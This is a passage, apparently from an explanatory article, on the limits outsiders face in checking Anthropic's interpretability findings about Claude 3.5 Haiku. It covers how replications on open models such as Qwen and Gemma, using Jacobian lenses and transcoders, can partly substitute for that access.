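Anthropic has not released the weights of its Claude models, and the transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku can't be used without them. But Anthropic published interactive versions of Haiku's graphs, so anyone can read the passages that activate the features in the Texas group and dispute the label. People with access to a Claude model can also test its behaviour, for instance by asking two-hop questions about facts that rarely appear together. They can do this only while Anthropic offers the model, whereas anyone who has downloaded an open model can keep testing it.

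To study Haiku's circuits, outsiders depend on the examples and totals that Anthropic chooses to publish. They can't draw attribution graphs for their own prompts or repeat the swap from Texas to California. They also can't test whether Haiku's transcoder turns two-step circuits into shortcuts, or measure how often the model plans its rhymes in a random sample of poems.

Open models are a partial substitute, and the Jacobian lens makes them easier to study. A cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute to train, but Nanda reports that a rough lens for a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model took about an hour on eight high-end chips. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, provides ready-made lenses for eight models. *JLence*, a software project, reimplements the method from its published description and runs it on a single Mac, using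 Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters.

Replications on open models can reveal errors in the method and show whether a finding extends to other models, but they can't confirm what happens inside Claude. Sonnet 4.5 may plan its poetry even if Qwen doesn't, and the original experiment could contain a mistake even if Qwen does. Even Nanda, who received an advance draft from Anthropic, ran his replication on an open model.
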